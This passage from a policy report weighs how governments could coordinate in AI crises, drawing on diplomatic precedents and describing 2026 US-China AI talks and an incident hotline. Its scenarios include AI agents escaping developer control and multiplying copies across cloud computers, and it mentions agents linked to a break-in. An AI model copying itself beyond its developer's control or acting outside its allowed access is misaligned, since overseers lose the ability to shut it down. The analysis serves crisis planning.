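Two generals, not the competition, started the war, and Norway's ambassador later admitted to "wishful thinking" about how the talks were going. But the overlap took up a lot of diplomats' time and probably made it easier for the generals to avoid talks they disliked.

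AI makes this failure more likely because there are already so many forums for discussing AI. On the first day of scenario A, the G7, the network of AI security institutes and Pax Silica might each arrange a call. One might ask a cloud company to delete the escaped copies while another asked it to keep them as evidence, and the company could follow whichever request was cheaper. Governments can prevent most of this by agreeing beforehand who leads for which kind of incident, though they would still have to accept somebody else's lead on the day.

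### The weakest common position

A group that needs everyone's consent may settle on whatever the most reluctant member will accept. The Balkan group did this in July 1994, when it could agree only to extend and better enforce sanctions that had already failed. The sign of this failure is that the group adopts a "new" measure its members were mostly taking already.

A group's consensus can also end up at its strongest member's position. The Middle East Quartet (the US, Russia, the EU and the UN) had led international policy on Israel and the Palestinians since 2002. When the Islamist movement Hamas won the Palestinian elections in 2006, the UN's envoy, Álvaro de Soto, wanted members to deal with it in different ways towards a common end. He had earlier run the El Salvador talks with the first group of friends. Under American pressure, the UN instead accepted the Quartet's conditions, and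 Hamas was left isolated. In a leaked report, de Soto called the Quartet "pretty much a group of friends of the US". He was hardly neutral, having lost the argument, but he was well placed to judge the group.

Both versions are likely with AI. A weak response does more harm in scenario A than it did in Bosnia, because governments can tighten sanctions in September that were too mild in July, whereas escaped copies keep multiplying. Pre-authorised steps would help with this, but they would do little about American dominance, because the other members would often have to accept Washington's plan or have none.

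### Members help one side while sitting at the table

In January 2020 Angela Merkel and the UN Secretary-General brought the main outside powers in Libya's civil war to Berlin. Turkey backed the recognised government, while Egypt, the UAE and Russia backed General Khalifa Haftar, who was attacking the capital. After six preparatory meetings, the outside powers all agreed to a 55-point text and promised not to interfere in the fighting. Weapons shipments soon resumed, and in July Egypt threatened to intervene.

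This failure shows when members' behaviour in the conflict doesn't change after they sign. Even so, the Berlin conference helped to launch talks among Libyans that produced a lasting ceasefire. A group can succeed despite some cheating if the warring parties are ready to stop fighting.

Cheating is easier to hide in an AI crisis. A ship carrying weapons to Libya has to sail there, and someone may photograph it. In scenario B, the attack on power grids and water systems, a member could shelter the attacker by doing nothing. A member that obtained stolen model weights could keep a copy on a few drives. Other members might be unable to attribute either act for months.

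It is also quite likely that a member's own company or agency would have caused the crisis. The closest precedent is the Friends of Georgia, a group that dealt with the breakaway region of Abkhazia. Russia was a member alongside France, Germany, the UK and the US, but disagreed with them about the region's status. The group kept control of the Security Council's texts on the conflict but brought the conflict no closer to a settlement. The group ended in 2008, when Russia invaded Georgia.

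Nobody had to include Russia in that group, but an AI group can hardly leave out the US or China. If a developer lost control of its agents, the developer's home government would probably know the most, have the power to switch the model off, and have a strong reason to play the problem down. The problem would be worse if a government agency had caused the crisis, such as a spy service whose AI hacking tool had spread beyond its target, because the government might not admit that the tool existed.

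A group could limit the damage by splitting the roles. The responsible member would carry out the shutdown and answer questions, while another member chaired the meetings and drafted the public account. A member that had agreed to this split in advance would find it awkward to back out, but the group could not force it to answer honestly.

### Groups that last too long, or replace something better

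The Universal Rights Group, a think tank, found that the UN's groups of friends tend to dissolve or stagnate, though it has no clear figures and inferred this from the way news of their meetings tapers off. The Middle East Quartet fits this pattern. It has never formally closed, but a UN envoy who took up his post in 2015 found it "basically defunct".

The think tank suggests narrower aims and a fixed end date. But a group can also close too early. In September 2016 the UN Secretary-General proposed winding down a group on Myanmar because the country had made progress. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a crackdown that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims into Bangladesh. An AI group would need duty officers even during years without a crisis, so a review every two years would be safer than a closing date.

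A successful group can also harm formal institutions. Brosig and Karlsrud (2024), in *How Ad Hoc Coalitions Deinstitutionalize International Institutions*, examined the multinational force fighting the jihadist group Boko Haram and that force's relationship with the African Union. They argue that such coalitions weaken formal bodies by bypassing their decision procedures, wearing down their established ways of working and drawing away resources. The sign of this is that money and decisions move to the coalition while the formal body keeps the responsibility.

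This is one military case, and the article also traces the shift to formal bodies' own failure to solve problems or adapt, so the coalition may be a result of their weakness as much as a cause of it. *Ad hoc coalitions and their consequences for international security* (Karlsrud, Hofmann and Reykers, 2024) credits such coalitions with being quick to set up and easy to dissolve, but finds that they have a patchy long-term record and weak accountability. *Integrating ad hoc coalitions in international conflict management* (2025) recommends connecting them to the UN and regional organisations, including on logistics and on accountability for money and human rights.

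There are few established AI institutions for a contact group to weaken, so the main danger is that it would take the place of one that governments might otherwise build. If the group handled its first crisis adequately, the pressure for binding rules could fade. Biedermann and Stephen point out that members can easily leave non-binding arrangements, and a member might do so in the second crisis. The group would also take up experts' time, which is a more immediate problem. Few people can analyse a runaway model, and those on a crisis rota have less time for the testing that might prevent a crisis.

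### Rivals who did cooperate

The US and Russia had cooperated impressively on Syria two years before the Vienna meeting. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people near Damascus, and the US threatened air strikes. On 14 September the two governments agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Kimball's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* reproduces the text, which gave Syria a week to list its full stockpile and until mid-2014 to get rid of it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a treaty body, would check the work.

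Russia helped move the chemicals inside Syria, and the US supplied a ship that destroyed them at sea. By June 2014 all the declared material had left the country or been destroyed, according to UN News' *Removal of Syria's chemical weapons material complete, announces OPCW-UN mission* (2014).

In a master's thesis, *Can the United States and Russia Cooperate?*, Ward (2017) compared this deal with the Syria Support Group's task forces and concluded that conflicting aims need not prevent useful cooperation, and can even help it. The comparison is useful because the same two governments succeeded with the deal and then mostly failed with the task forces, in the same war. The chemical weapons deal was narrow, with checkable dates and amounts, and the two sides had already agreed on the size of Syria's stockpile. Most importantly, neither had to give up the outcome it wanted, since Assad could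 lose his chemical weapons and stay in power. The threat of air strikes also gave him a reason to cooperate that a well-drafted agreement could not have provided by itself.

The deal was between two governments and relied on a treaty body, so it is better evidence for narrow tasks than for contact groups. It was also incomplete. Kimball thought at the time that Assad would find it difficult to hide weapons from the inspectors, but in May 2026 the OPCW reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

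The equivalent in scenario A would be a list of escaped copies with a deadline for suspending each one. Rivals could work through that list without agreeing on who was to blame or when the model could be used again. But the developer's list might be incomplete too, and unlike a forgotten bomb, a missed copy could multiply.

### When members disagree that there is a crisis

The Balkan group did nothing about Albania in 1997 partly because its members disagreed about how serious the situation was. The same could easily happen in an AI crisis, because the early evidence would be technical and the developer's home government might have seen far more of it than the other members. Triggers agreed in advance would narrow the disagreement, but somebody would still have to judge whether an incident met them.

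The group can choose how many members must agree that there is a crisis before the response starts. Suppose six members judge independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real crisis on the first day and a 5 per cent chance of seeing one where there is none. These numbers are invented.

| Members needed | Response starts in a real crisis | Response starts in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
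| All six | 26% | Almost never |
| Any two | 99.8% | 3% |
| Any one | 99.99% | 26% |

Two looks like the best number, but in practice the members would all be reading the same report from the same developer. They would often be wrong together, so the rule would help less than it appears to in the table. Two close allies could also use it against a rival's company. The rule would therefore be reasonable only for reversible steps. A member could still refuse to act on its own territory, but it would have to refuse openly instead of quietly withholding its consent.

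Organizers could also avoid disagreement by inviting only like-minded governments. Whitfield warns that such groups are prone to groupthink, and gives Sudan before the war as an example. An AI contact group made up of allies might hear mostly from American developers and share their blind spots.

### What no design removes

Agreeing on a leader in advance should prevent most of the competition between groups, and regular reviews should identify any group that has stopped working. With pre-authorised steps and a two-member trigger, members would get the first two days' work done even if they were quarrelling.

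The two failures that AI makes most likely are harder to fix. Under any rules, a government can hide its own agency's mistake, at least until someone else finds the evidence. No procedure will persuade a government to give up a lead in AI that it thinks its security depends on. A group could propose a pause that applies to everyone, but that only works if members can check on one another, and they are least likely to allow checks when they trust each other least.

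## What could a contact group add to the channels that already exist?

A contact group can fail in so many ways that it is worth setting up only if it would do something no other body does. By late 2026 the US and China had agreed on a direct line for AI incidents, the AI security institutes had an international network, and the G7, the UN and the world's financial regulators were all working on AI.

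### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a way to manage the risks of advanced AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China sent officials from several ministries and its internet regulator, and seemed more interested in using the talks to steady the whole relationship, as the two countries' climate talks had once done. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round.

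The US and China returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first put out no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* took this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready.

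In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. Later that month, CNN reported that an AI system had nearly caused a military incident in the spring. As the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) retells the story in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless.

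On 20 September, two days after CNN's report, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese negotiators in Manhattan. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, Bessent said the next day that both sides had agreed to an "incident line". The White House confirmed the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and Beijing confirmed it a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

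Wang thinks the cargo ship is the reason the incident line was set up, because the dates fit closely. But neither government has linked the two, and they had already agreed in May to hold talks. The line would probably not have helped with the ship anyway, since a commander who thinks a ship is carrying weapons parts is unlikely to phone the ship's government before boarding.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release, and that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue.

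Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither account mentions the incident line. By early December neither government had announced a separate round of AI talks or said that the line was working. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

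The agreement on military decisions is welcome, but humans were involved throughout the cargo ship case, and most of them believed the chatbot.

### Who would answer, and what would happen next?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said only that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models.

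The Treasury seems to be responsible for the American end of the AI line for now, which is odd because it has little to do with AI laboratories or cyber defence. In September, Wang could find no Chinese agency that had clearly taken on the other end. China's commerce ministry said that the September talks on AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This helped the dialogue start quickly, because the negotiators already knew each other. But if the trade talks broke down, the officials responsible for the AI line might stop meeting too. So far the dialogue has continued despite the accusations about distillation, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again.

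The two sides also disagree about what the line is for. According to Wang, they had not settled who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and Beijing did not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports exchanging reports of safety incidents but says China would not accept a framework "defined unilaterally by the US". This is a reasonable worry. If each side reported only what it considered serious, an American duty officer might send ten alerts a year and receive none, and Washington would soon conclude that Beijing was hiding something.

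Even a line that worked perfectly would have done little in the summer of 2026. OpenAI went public about a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so Washington could have given Beijing only a day's notice of something Beijing could do nothing about. The line would matter much more if copies of an American agent were running on Chinese computers, as they might be in scenario A. In scenario B, the attack on power grids and water systems, the victim would want to ask about somebody else's model or about an attacker on the other side's territory, and Bessent's description doesn't clearly cover such questions.

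### Why hotlines disappoint

Hotlines between the US and China have a poor record. The presidents got a direct line in 1998. A year later NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Clinton's call for about a week. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan in 2001, the American ambassador phoned his Chinese contacts for hours without getting an answer. The defence ministries set up their own line in 2008, but a caller has to give 48 hours' notice. In scenario A, 50 copies that doubled every 12 hours would become 800 during that notice period.

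The equipment worked every time. Chinese officials tend not to speak to foreigners in a crisis until the leadership has decided what to say, and not answering can be a way of showing anger. Some also dislike crisis lines on principle, arguing that the US would feel freer to take risks near China's coast if it had a good way to calm things down afterwards, as a driver with a seat belt might go faster.

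The most successful lines are the ones that carry routine messages. Since 1988 the US and Russia (at first the Soviet Union) have run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where duty officers work around the clock and send each other notices of missile launches and other routine events in a fixed format. The receiving officer can acknowledge a notice without asking permission. Operators of the older Moscow–Washington hotline test it every hour and have sometimes sent passages from novels as test messages.

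Routine traffic keeps a channel open but cannot make the other side cooperate. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the risk reduction centres to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The Russians confirmed receipt the next day, but they sent a proper reply only after the election, denying the interference.

Scenario A looks more like a missile notice than the embassy bombing. Both governments would want the agents stopped, and the message would ask for a technical step, such as suspending accounts, that a Chinese official could take without apologising or admitting anything. Scenario B would be closer to 1999 and 2016, because an angry government would be phoning the one it suspects. The new line is therefore most likely to fail in the scenario that could lead to war.

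### How to get an answer

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they need each other's help. They wrote the paper at the end of the September summit for the Institute for Security and Technology, which also works on communication systems that could survive a war. For an AI line, that could mean sending a test message every day and using it for a real but minor incident every few months.

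The line also needs a source of information, because a Treasury official can't warn Beijing about an escape that no company has reported to the Treasury. In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed that the US government name a single coordinator to collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities from companies and pass them to the people who could defend against them. They had American defenders in mind, but the same office could run the American end of the line.

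China would need a matching office, which may be hard to set up. The Asia Society paper argues that bureaucratic capacity may limit the dialogue sooner than mistrust does, because so many agencies have overlapping responsibilities for AI. An alert from Washington would have to go to China's foreign ministry, then to the internet regulator or the industry ministry, and then to a cloud company. If each step took four hours, the alert would reach the company after 12 hours, by which time the number of copies would have doubled.

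Agreeing how to respond to an alert would help as much as agreeing what should trigger one. For example, the receiving side could promise to acknowledge an alert within one hour, suspend any listed accounts within six and report what it found within 24. If it refused to do so, the sender would at least know on the first day.

### Bodies with more members

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed a network of AI security institutes in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding members include the US, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The network's experts run joint tests of AI models and compare the results, so in scenario A they could probably agree sooner than anyone else outside the developer on what an escaped agent was able to do. They have no power to order a company to do anything, and their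 agreements with developers can stop them from sharing what they know. The network has no duty officers and no procedure for emergencies.

The G7's Hiroshima process, launched in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The code asks them to report incidents and share information about them, and the OECD collects their accounts of how they follow it. None of this happens within hours. The G7 governments can act much faster, since their officials know each other and their leaders can hold a call the same day. Their financial authorities practised a joint response to a large cyberattack in 2019 and again in 2024. But the G7 does not include China or any government in Southeast Asia, where many of the new data centres are.

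The UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts in February 2026, and the US voted against it. The panel reviews existing research and writes a report each year. Governments discuss that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also meets once a year, so if a crisis began in August, they would have to wait eleven months for the next session. Neither body can investigate an incident or tell a government to act, and both deal only with non-military AI.

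The US is unlikely to let them do more. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). When asked in September whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that China was changing its approach, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should remain the main channel (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). China has also been building its own following, and in July it announced in Shanghai AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times (2026)). In an emergency, each of the two leading powers might therefore turn to a forum that the other distrusts.

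The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries and territories, including the US and China, plus the EU. It has no binding powers, but most of its members have strong powers at home. In 2025 it published a common format for financial firms to report technology failures. AI companies lack a common format like this.

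In scenario C, the failure of an AI provider, the board would be the best place to find out which banks were in trouble and to stop regulators from giving contradictory instructions. It could not help the hospitals, and central bankers have no authority over an AI provider, only over the banks that use it.

### Back-channels, response teams and exercises

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House propose three additions to this landscape, and all of them are cheaper than a new institution.

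A contact group could keep unofficial channels open between rivals when their governments aren't speaking. The best existing example is a series of talks between American and Chinese experts. The 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, drew more than 30 people, including a former senior Pentagon official, according to Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing. They worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". An alert would depend on this kind of definition, which the two governments could borrow.

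A back-channel would be most useful in scenario B. A Chinese scholar might be able to tell an American one that Beijing was investigating, days before the foreign ministry could say so. The American would have to judge whether the Chinese scholar had been in touch with anyone senior, and neither of them would have the power to close a cloud account.

The rapid-response teams of experts from allied states would fill the most obvious gap in the institutes' network, which has nobody on duty at night. But because the experts would come only from allied states, Beijing would be very unlikely to let them examine computers in China, so they would understand an agent's escape from a Chinese developer least. The network could get around part of this problem by agreeing with Chinese experts on a common form for describing an escaped agent, so that each side could do its own diagnosis and send the other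 the result.

Exercises would show whether these arrangements work. Most crisis exercises put officials in a room for a day with a script, which is useful for revealing confusion about who is in charge. The incident line needs a more demanding test, in which someone sends an alert without warning at 3 a.m. Beijing time and measures how long it takes to reach a named person at a cloud company. Both governments might find the result embarrassing, so they may prefer to agree not to publish it.

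### What is missing

The table compares these kinds of channel on the five tasks of an AI crisis, assuming that each one works roughly as its members intend.

| Task | Hotline between two governments | Technical network | Formal body | Contact group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the incident | Passes on a warning that one side already has | Good at recognising a pattern once companies share data | Usually learns from the news | No better than its members' companies and intelligence services |
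| Attribution | One government's word, which the other may not believe | Can find the technical cause but not accuse a state | Slow, though its findings carry weight | Can name a culprit jointly, unless the culprit is a member |
| Deciding how to respond | Only what the two agree on | No authority | Most legitimate, rarely the same week | Several governments, in days |
| Acting | Each side acts at home | Advises those who act | Through members' own regulators, if at all | Each member acts at home, at an agreed time |
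| Informing the public | Secret by design | Can publish technical findings | Wide reach, but late | A common message in a day or two |

Companies, computer emergency teams and the institutes' network can handle detection and the technical part of attribution without a contact group, whose diplomats would only slow them down.

A contact group can help before a crisis by getting governments to promise what they will do when a warning comes. It adds nothing to the delivery of the warning, which an emergency team can send to every government at once. Suppose copies of an agent are running in 25 countries. An American official calling the other 24 governments one by one, at ten minutes a call, would need four hours, but an emergency team can send the same list to all of them in one message.

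A contact group could give several governments a place to make a joint decision in the first week, which no existing channel does. In scenario A, somebody has to decide when the developer may switch its model back on, and whether every cloud company should take a harsher step if suspending accounts does not work. The US–China line leaves out the other countries with copies of the model on their computers. The G7 and the institutes' network leave out China. The Financial Stability Board includes both the US and China but deals only with finance, and the UN's AI bodies would not meet in time.

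Scenario C has a smaller gap of the same kind. The board could look after the banks, and the provider's engineers would restore the service, but no existing body could decide whether a hospital in Nairobi or one in Ohio should get it back first. Scenario B also has a gap, but a contact group might not fill it. If the suspected attacker were working from China, the G7 could respond without China, and the line to Beijing could carry the questions. A group that included China would have trouble doing either.

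The G20 comes closest to filling the gap already, because it includes both powers and most of the large economies. In March 2020 its leaders held an emergency video summit on COVID-19, 15 days after the World Health Organization called it a pandemic. Its members could meet faster than that in an AI crisis if they tried, but the G20 has no officials on call for the purpose, and its chair changes every year.

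If an American developer's agents were running mostly on American and Chinese computers, a good communication line between Washington and Beijing might be enough for the first two days. But other governments would learn only afterwards how long their own hospitals and companies would be without the model. A contact group would matter most to them, because it is the only one of the four arrangements that would let them object before that was decided.
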